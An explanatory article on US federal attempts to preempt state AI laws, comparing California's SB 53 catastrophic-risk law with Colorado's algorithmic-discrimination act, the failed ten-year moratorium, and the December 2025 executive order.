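# Federal attempts to override state AI laws, and why catastrophe laws and discrimination laws fared differently

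## What are the two kinds of state AI law, and how can the federal government override them?

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has not passed a general AI law, and several states have passed their own. Since 2025, the president and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to stop them. One proposal was a moratorium that would have banned states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The federal effort has also included a lawsuit, agency statements and a series of bills in Congress.

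Two kinds of state AI law have fared very differently under federal pressure. A catastrophe law imposes duties that concern only mass casualties or very large damage from the most powerful AI models. California enacted one in September 2025, and New York has another, the RAISE Act. A discrimination law is meant to stop AI systems from disadvantaging people by race, sex, age or another protected trait. The main example is Colorado's 2024 act, which was also a broad harm law because it covered everyday uses of AI from hiring to housing. Colorado repealed the act before its duties began, while the California and New York laws remained law and became models for federal bills.

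### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train very large models. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

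"Catastrophic risk" has a numerical definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
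- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and a developer is not responsible for the risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

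A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its models against theft, and uses outside evaluators. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers must publish a much less detailed report, covering such things as the release date and intended uses.

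SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The law bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation.

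None of this sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, described it as a "very light-touch approach" with no particular standards for the disclosures. A company with a modest framework complies if it publishes the framework, follows it and describes it honestly. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

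### Colorado's SB 24-205

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which Governor Jared Polis signed that May, focused on decisions about individual people. It defined an AI system as "high-risk" if the system made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, at what cost or on what terms a Colorado resident got education, employment, lending or other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

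Any AI output that assisted in a decision and could change the outcome was a substantial factor, even if the system did not make the decision itself. The size of the model made no difference. If a landlord's software scored each applicant and the landlord looked at the scores before choosing a tenant, the software was probably high-risk. Calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters were excluded unless someone used them in that way.

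The act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people on the basis of age, race, sex, disability, religion or another protected trait. The words "treatment" and "impact" correspond to two ideas in American discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when an employer sets its software to reject everyone over fifty. Disparate impact means disadvantaging a protected group through a neutral practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the employer instead trains the software on the résumés of its best current staff, who are mostly under thirty-five. The software may come to favor short careers and recent qualifications, and therefore reject older applicants at a much higher rate, though nobody mentioned age. A system that learns from past data can easily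 produce this result without its makers noticing.

Bullock (2025) stresses in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the Colorado act's definition covered a difference in outcomes between groups only if the difference was unlawful. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the act "a pretty bad law", so he is not reading it narrowly to defend it.

The definition of algorithmic discrimination also exempted the use of a high-risk system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could thus use AI to find more women to apply for engineering jobs, but the act had no exemption for using AI to reduce the number of women in the pool. A separate exemption let companies test their own systems for bias.

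The act's central duty required developers (the companies that build an AI system) and deployers (the companies that use it on people) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Because "reasonable care" leaves a lot to a court's judgment, the act added a rebuttable presumption. In a suit by the attorney general, the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had met the act's more specific requirements, unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

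A developer had to give deployers documentation on the system's training data, known limitations and bias tests. A deployer had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment for its high-risk systems at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its input and output data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, the steps taken against that risk, and monitoring after launch. The deployer also had to tell people before using the system to help make a decision about them. Anyone who got an unfavorable decision was entitled to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

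Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk-management program and the impact assessments if they met other conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care and give consumers the required notices.

A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice, which carried a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024). The note lists district attorneys among the enforcers, but the act allowed only the attorney general to enforce it and barred private lawsuits under it. The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but legislators later moved the date to June 30, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Fiscal Note* (2025).

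### One company under both statutes

A hypothetical company does business in both states, trains a model above California's computing threshold, earns several billion dollars a year, and sells employers a hiring tool built on the model.

First, a user makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from the model and releases it in a train station, seriously injuring sixty people. Under SB 53, the company must report the incident, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company ignored its own framework or misled the public about the risk. But the law would not have stopped the company from releasing the model, and it gives the victims no new right to compensation. If the police had caught the user before anyone was hurt, the company would probably have had nothing to report, because this kind of incident must be reported only if it causes actual harm. Colorado's act would not have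 applied, since the model made no decision about anyone's job, loan or home.

Suppose the hiring tool turns away qualified applicants over fifty at twice the rate of younger ones. Under Colorado's act, both the company, as developer, and every employer using the tool, as deployer, would have owed reasonable care. SB 53 does not apply, no matter how many applicants are turned away, because a lost job offer is neither a serious injury nor property damage, and unfair hiring is not on the list of catastrophic incidents. An employer that only buys the tool has no duties under SB 53 anyway, because it has never trained a frontier model.

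The statutes also differ greatly in how many firms they cover, though neither contains a count. MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers that SB 53 targets. Few companies train models on that scale, so there are probably only a handful of large frontier developers, or perhaps a dozen or so.

Colorado's act had no revenue threshold, and its definition of a deployer included anyone doing business in the state who used a high-risk system. The National Law Review warned employers that they would "almost certainly" be deployers, particularly in hiring. The act therefore probably covered thousands of firms, and possibly many more. State offices disagreed about how much the act covered. Colorado's Judicial Department assumed that the act covered any work done by an electronic system instead of a human, so the department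 estimated that it would need $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for probation services. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff assumed a narrower reading and budgeted no new money.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service report (Sykes and Vanatko, 2019), explains that this clause is the basis for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, or may do so only within limits. A court then has to decide which state laws the wording displaces.

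Conflict preemption needs no such wording. It arises in two ways. In the first, a company cannot obey both laws, for example if a federal rule required it to keep a safety test secret and a state law required it to publish the same test. The Supreme Court has interpreted this kind of conflict fairly broadly, in companies' favor. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note in *Federal Preemption*, a later edition of the same primer, that compliance with both laws can count as "impossible" even when the company could ask federal regulators for permission or stop selling the product. In the second, a company could obey both laws, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted, such as a single uniform system of regulation. Courts also recognize field preemption, where federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

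Congress also chooses how much state law to displace. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum but allows stronger state laws. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. Ceiling preemption displaces stronger state laws too. Congress usually sets a floor by including a savings clause, a provision that preserves some state law. A guide from Duke University (2022) cites a section of the federal Civil Rights Act as another kind of savings clause, which preserves people's liability under state common law.

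Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within 30 days. California could keep its 15-day deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, companies would have the full 30 days. A moratorium enacted as express preemption is harsher than either, because it removes the state rule and need not replace it with a federal one.

California's legislators prepared for a federal law when they wrote SB 53, which does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The act also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent or stricter, and a company can then meet California's reporting duty by following the federal rule. SB 53 itself preempts city and county rules on the same subject.

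### Executive orders and conditions on federal money

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, as the law firm Steptoe explains in its account of the December 2025 order. It is not a statute, and preemption requires federal law. The order could tell officials to look for ways to defeat state AI laws, but it could not cancel one. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) adds that Congress has not given the president that power.

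Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations only where Congress has given them the authority. The executive order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. Bullock thinks this would probably fail in court, because the commission's governing statute is about telecommunications services and AI is not one. The Justice Department can also sue a state, but it must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. There is little federal AI law for a state law to conflict with.

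The remaining tool is a condition on federal grants, which leaves the state law valid but withholds money from a state that keeps it. *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order*, from the newsletter aiforlawyers, describes the classic case. In 1984, Congress tied some highway funds to a minimum drinking age of 21 instead of preempting state alcohol laws. Every state eventually complied, with Wyoming the last to do so in 1988. A state that can do without the money can keep its law, and companies there must still obey it.

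The Supreme Court upheld the drinking-age condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) but set limits on grant conditions. A condition must serve the general welfare, give states clear notice, relate to the purpose of the program, and not violate another part of the Constitution. It also must not put so much pressure on states that it amounts to compulsion. The Court later found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, where states stood to lose more than 10 percent of their overall budgets.

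These limits matter because the federal government has tried to use a broadband program, BEAD, as leverage over state AI laws. Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without it, and about $21 billion of that is potentially at stake. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, calculates that even the most exposed states would lose only 2 to 3 percent of a year's spending. West Virginia would lose about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. Bullock thinks one could argue that withholding the money would be unconstitutionally coercive, but the argument looks weak when the losses are this small.

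Notice is the more serious problem for the administration. States must be able to find the condition in the statute, or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group with a stake in the outcome, but Bullock similarly argues that Congress set a formula for distributing the money and did not authorize officials to withhold it for unrelated policy goals. Congress could fix this problem by writing the condition into law, which the president cannot do by executive order.

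Even so, a state with the better argument might wait years for its money. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies, and instructed the courts to uphold them unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States may find a way around those provisions, but nobody can be sure in advance. Bullock expects the threat alone to discourage some legislatures. The effect would be uneven, because California and New York can afford to forgo the funds, while smaller rural states, many of them conservative, need the broadband money much more.

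## What was the ten-year moratorium, and why did the Senate reject it 99 to 1?

In the summer of 2025, Congress came close to enacting a broadband condition of this kind. The House first proposed an outright ban on enforcing state AI laws for ten years. The Senate turned the ban into a condition on broadband money, and two senators then negotiated a shorter version with more exceptions. The proposal was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a huge package of tax and spending measures that Republican leaders wanted to pass by July 4.

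### The House clause

A House committee approved the ban on May 14 by 29 to 24, along party lines, according to the National Law Review's *US House of Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). Eight days later the full House passed the bill 215 to 214. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported at the time that taxes and spending got far more attention than the AI clause.

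The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the clause and its definitions. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". A credit score calculated with decades-old statistics would probably have qualified, so the ban would have reached well beyond what most people call AI.

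The clause had a few exceptions:

- laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits;
- requirements in a general law that treated AI in the same way as other systems with comparable functions;
- reasonable fees that covered the state's costs;
- any provision with a criminal penalty.

House Republicans added the last exception shortly before the floor vote. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that it would let states keep enforcing their laws on child sexual abuse material.

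The word "and" joined the exemption's conditions about purpose, requirements and fees, so read literally, a general consumer-protection rule was exempt only if its main purpose was also to promote AI. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the clause, said states could keep applying laws against fraud and deception as long as those laws did not target AI.

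The moratorium would have blocked both catastrophe laws and discrimination laws, because both target AI. It covered future laws as well as existing ones, so it would have blocked SB 53, which California enacted that September. SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports, which are documentation requirements on AI models. No similar duty applies to other software, and the law's penalties are civil.

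Colorado's act fitted the ban even more closely. The landlord's software that scores applicants would have been an automated decision system, and the act's "substantial factor" test resembles the clause's "materially influence". The act required impact assessments and notices only for AI, again with civil penalties. Older civil rights statutes would probably have survived as general laws, so a rejected job applicant could still have sued for employment discrimination. But the employer would not have had to assess the hiring tool beforehand.

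Critics of the clause noticed both effects. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) tested the clause against five groups of state laws, including those on transparency and accountability for developers and deployers. *Stop AI Preemption*, Branch's brief for the consumer group Public Citizen, listed protections against algorithmic discrimination among the laws that states would lose.

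### A ban becomes a condition on money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held only 53 seats, so they put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass with a simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not really about the budget out of such bills. The House had paired its ban with $500 million for the Commerce Department's own computer systems, but the ban itself had little to do with federal spending. It would probably have violated the rule, as Inside Global Tech (2025) explained.

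Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium. His June 5 text, which the Transparency Coalition reprinted in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the ten years and most of the definitions, but a state that broke the moratorium would now lose BEAD money. The bill added $500 million to the program and let states spend BEAD funds on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. It also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

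The argument then turned to how much money a state would lose. Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake, but his June text withheld any "amounts made available to carry out this section", and that section governed the whole $42.45 billion program. Cruz revised the wording later that month. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued in an analysis on the committee's website that the new version still froze all of the program's funding. She gave the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million. Arnold and Bullock (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, thought a court would most likely read the text her way.

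On June 27, Senate parliamentarian Elizabeth MacDonough advised that the provision could stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

This made the moratorium much weaker. The version Cruz took to the floor three days later set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk contracts, which left $475 million, or a little under $10 million per state if divided equally. California could have turned that down and kept all its AI laws. But the text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), let federal officials take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted a share and then enforced an AI law. That phrase was not clearly limited to the new money, so a state that accepted a share might have put its original broadband grant at risk as well.

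### The case for a moratorium

Supporters mainly argued that companies could not cope with fifty different sets of rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he found it very hard to imagine how his company would comply. Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as a top priority, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. That comparison fits the moratorium somewhat poorly, because the European Union has its own AI law, while Congress was proposing to remove the state rules without replacing them.

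The size of the patchwork depends on whether one counts bills or enacted laws. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of more than 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up across the nation", but most of these were bills. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta among others, later counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Even 131 new laws in part of a year is a lot for a small company to read, but nearly nine in ten of the bills had not passed.

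A central argument for the moratorium was that start-ups, unlike large developers, can't afford lawyers in every state. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called compliance with many state regimes "a complete barrier to entry" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements published by Cruz's staff. This argument has some force against a law like Colorado's, which applied to small firms as well as large ones, but much less against a law like SB 53, whose main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue.

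The same endorsements repeatedly mention China, out of concern that state rules would slow American companies while Chinese competitors caught up. None of them gives a figure for the delay or names a product that a state law had held back. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, objected both to California, which would later pass SB 53, and to Colorado, which had passed the discrimination law. It said that "states like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death".

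Supporters also wanted to give Congress time to write a national law. Obernolte wanted to stop the states first because he blamed state legislators for the failure of a federal privacy law. He said they felt "a creative ownership" of the laws they had already written and resisted any federal replacement. If he was right, each year of state lawmaking would make a national AI law harder to pass. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and her colleagues replied that states had acted only because Congress had not. A ten-year ban would also have removed one of the industry's main reasons to want a federal law.

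### Who opposed it

Opposition to the provision was unusually wide. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. The 17 were a majority of the country's Republican governors and were led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a press secretary in Trump's first term. At least 260 state legislators signed a joint letter, and Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, noted that the opponents included legislators from all 50 states.

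The outside groups had little in common politically. Cantwell's statement mentions the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. The Markup, a technology news site, adds the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals.

These groups wanted to protect different things. In *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press that parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, had sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She wrote that the moratorium would give companies a license to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

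Musicians worried that the moratorium would block Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Nashville's country music industry had championed the law, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, defended it. She did not object to preemption in principle, but she said at a hearing in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace the state ones.

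Other Republicans objected that the moratorium would take power away from the states. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky regarded it as federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the bill in May, but by the end of June she was threatening to vote against the final version if it still included the moratorium. Her threat mattered because the House had passed the bill by a single vote.

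Few of these people were defending Colorado's law or the catastrophe bills. Cantwell did circulate an outline of the moratorium's effects that covered civil rights, and AI safety advocates joined the campaign. But when she summed up what states could now continue to regulate, she named robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

### The deal and its collapse

Even if every Democrat voted to remove the provision, four Republicans would have to join them. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed it from the start of the Senate debate. Without her, and if nobody else switched, the vote to remove it would have tied 50–50, and a tied amendment fails. Cruz therefore had good reason to bargain with her in particular.

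They reached an agreement on Sunday, June 29. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed examples of general laws that states could still enforce, including those on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also corrected the stray "and" in the House text, so a general law no longer had to promote AI to qualify.

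But a phrase at the end of the list let states enforce these laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the phrase probably defeated the purpose of the list. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so almost all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a company could call that disproportionate. They considered whether the phrase might limit only the last item in the list, the common law, but rejected this reading because a comma separated the phrase from everything before it. They also expected that companies themselves could sue to block enforcement, so Tennessee might have had to defend its law in court even if it eventually won.

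Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute's defense of the deal, read the phrase differently and expected the opposite problem, in which states would disguise AI rules as general laws to qualify for the exception. He also wrote that the new list only clarified what was already true, in which case Blackburn had gained little beyond the shorter term. Arnold and Bullock's reading of the wording seems stronger, though a court might well have tried to save laws that Congress had specifically listed.

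The deal offered almost no protection to the two kinds of state law that later mattered most, those on catastrophic risk and those on discrimination. It had no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. Colorado's discrimination act would have had difficulty qualifying for the exception for laws on deceptive practices, which covered only generally applicable laws. Colorado might have argued that its act treated violations as deceptive trade practices, but the act regulated only AI systems.

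Opposition grew quickly on Monday. A coalition of more than 130 organizations, many concerned with children's safety, warned that the new wording endangered the laws it was supposed to protect, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which Cantwell's office released. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called the phrase about burdens a massive loophole. Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

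Blackburn abandoned the deal that night. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She then joined Cantwell in offering a new amendment to remove the provision.

The Senate took up the moratorium during an all-night session of votes on the budget bill. Cruz first called up the compromise, which still had Blackburn's name on it. He said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its failure on outside interests, among them China, the governor of California, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI", but did not mention the Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice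 vote, because many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter.

Blackburn replied that the states had legislated on new technology and that Congress had shown it could not, and she asked for a roll call. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with Cruz among the 99. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. He had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He did not explain his vote on the floor, and he also opposed the budget bill as a whole.

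### What the 99 votes meant

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the result a "resounding rebuke" (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). It was certainly a rebuke to a blanket ban without federal rules. But the 99-to-1 count is misleading, because the outcome was settled before the vote began.

By then the provision's own sponsor had asked the Senate to remove it. A Republican who liked the moratorium could not save it by voting against removal, and would have had to explain that vote to a governor, to parents and perhaps to musicians. Voting for removal carried no political risk. If Blackburn had accepted the voice vote, the Senate would not have recorded a tally.

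The Senate also never voted on the compromise. Cruz had withdrawn the amendment that reduced ten years to five, so the 99 senators voted to remove the ten-year version. A vote on the five-year version while the deal held would have been a far better test of support for the moratorium. Cruz had an obvious interest in claiming that he would have won that vote easily, but one of his opponents, Jim Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, came close to agreeing when he said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Judging by senators' public positions, real support was probably closer to half the chamber than to one percent.

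We also can't infer much from the vote about any particular state law, because a ban on nearly everything gives the defenders of each law a reason to oppose it. A senator who cared only about the ELVIS Act had to vote to remove the moratorium, even if she thought Colorado's impact assessments were absurd. A narrower ban could split this coalition. If Congress clearly exempted laws on children and artists, many of the moratorium's opponents would no longer have a stake in the outcome, and the remaining laws would need their own defenders. Blackburn had already said she would accept preemption once Congress passed federal protections for children and for privacy online.

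### The defense bill and the $600 billion estimate

After the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working toward preemption. By November, House Republican leaders were considering putting it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress always passes. Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce all supported a moratorium, either in that bill or by executive order, according to S&P Global (2025).

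The defense bill was not a reconciliation bill, so the Byrd Rule did not apply and Congress could have used it to ban state AI laws outright. But it needed 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Republicans needed the support of at least seven senators from outside their party.

Late that month, CCIA made a new argument. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, including $39 billion from cheaper contracts. The government spends roughly $1.3 trillion per decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. Wagener assumed that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. He multiplied the two to get a 3 percent gain, and assumed that contractors would pass all of it on in lower prices.

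The other $561 billion is tax revenue, and this part of the estimate is badly wrong. Wagener started from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035. He then took 17.3 percent of the extra output, the usual federal share, as tax. But that forecast is about the effect of AI, and Wagener credited all of it to preemption. His table compares the official economic forecast with one "with federal preemption", and includes the AI growth only in the second. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. Wagener himself expects some adoption without preemption, since he writes that it "would likely slow significantly".

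Wagener supposed that preemption would raise the gains from AI by 20 percent for contractors, but he didn't use the same assumption for tax revenue. If he had, the extra revenue would have been about $112 billion instead of $561 billion. The 20 percent is itself a guess, and he subtracted nothing for any harm that the state laws might have prevented.

The total had also grown suspiciously fast since May, when CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion during the first fight over the moratorium. Between the two versions, the contract savings shrank from $65 billion to $39 billion because Wagener lowered his figure for the productivity of workers who use AI. The tax revenue nearly tripled because he switched growth forecasts. A year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*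 (2026) pointed out that the $600 billion rested on CCIA's own assumptions.

The estimate did not persuade the Republicans who cared about states' powers. Greene, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Chip Roy of Texas all opposed putting preemption in the defense bill, according to Reason (2025). The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order against state AI laws but held it back after Republican lawmakers objected to that too. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill in early December, and Trump signed an executive order instead on December 11.

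## What did the December 2025 executive order do, and why did it name only Colorado's law?

In Executive Order 14365, Trump told federal officials to act against state AI laws by suing states, publishing a list of "onerous" laws, withholding broadband money, working through two regulatory commissions and preparing a bill for Congress. A November draft had criticized both California's SB 53 and Colorado's discrimination act. The signed order names only Colorado's act, but officials could still use most of its provisions against SB 53. A year later, most of these efforts were late or had produced little. The main exception was the threat to withhold broadband money, which made some state legislators back away from AI bills before any state had lost money over one.

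### The draft and the signed order

On November 18, 2025, Trump posted that state overregulation was threatening AI investment. The next day his administration circulated a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, published the full text.

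The draft described SB 53 as a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" about catastrophic risk. It accused Colorado of forcing AI models to "embed DEI in their programming" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and to produce false results. It blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", a version of the common accusation that large AI companies promote safety rules to burden their competitors.

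Trump signed a milder text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It omitted the passage on SB 53, the accusation of regulatory capture, and the word "DEI". It made three complaints about state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, states increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into models, and some states regulate beyond their borders. Colorado's act was the only example it gave. According to the order, the act could push developers into making their models give false answers, so that no protected group experiences "differential treatment or impact".

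Cutting the California passage also changed how the order would work. Under the draft, the Commerce Department had to list state laws that conflicted with the policy in section 1, which described SB 53 as burdensome and speculative. The signed order refers instead to section 2, a single sentence about American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Officials could still list SB 53, but they would have to decide for themselves that it was too burdensome.

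Most of the other edits also softened the order, as the clause-by-clause comparison in Broadband Breakfast's *Summary of Differences Between Draft and Final AI Executive Order* shows. The Justice Department's new task force could now challenge only laws inconsistent with the policy in section 2, and Commerce could also name state laws that promote innovation. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) noted that the final order also added a set of exemptions from the federal bill the White House planned to propose.

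### Why the California passage disappeared

The White House has not publicly explained why it cut the California passage, and reporters do not seem to have found out. The nearest thing to evidence is an interview that David Sacks, the White House adviser who championed the order, gave to Bloomberg the day after the signing. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York, but he called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive". The interview does not establish who removed the passage or why.

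The White House had probably not become friendlier to California. At the signing, Trump complained that companies could not be expected to seek approval in California, New York and Illinois (Hendrix 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). IAPP reported that he called such states "hostile actors". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI until the summer of 2026, later said in an interview, Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, that the administration did not want "especially New York and California, setting the rules for the road". But his example from California was SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, and he did not mention SB 53.

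The cut may have been part of a general effort to make the order sound less combative. That would explain why the order dropped the phrase about regulatory capture, but not why it only softened the complaint about Colorado while dropping the one about California.

Politics may partly explain why the order named only Colorado's law. Many Republicans disliked the effort to override state AI laws, and in the week of the signing, populists in Trump's movement took two alternative drafts to the White House, without success, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). These critics already thought the order favored AI companies, and criticizing a law about mass casualties would hardly have reassured them. Few of them were likely to defend a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Even Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had supported broad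 federal preemption to get rid of the act, which he had signed, as Bullock notes in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025). Colorado's law was therefore the easier target, but it is a guess that the drafters chose it for that reason.

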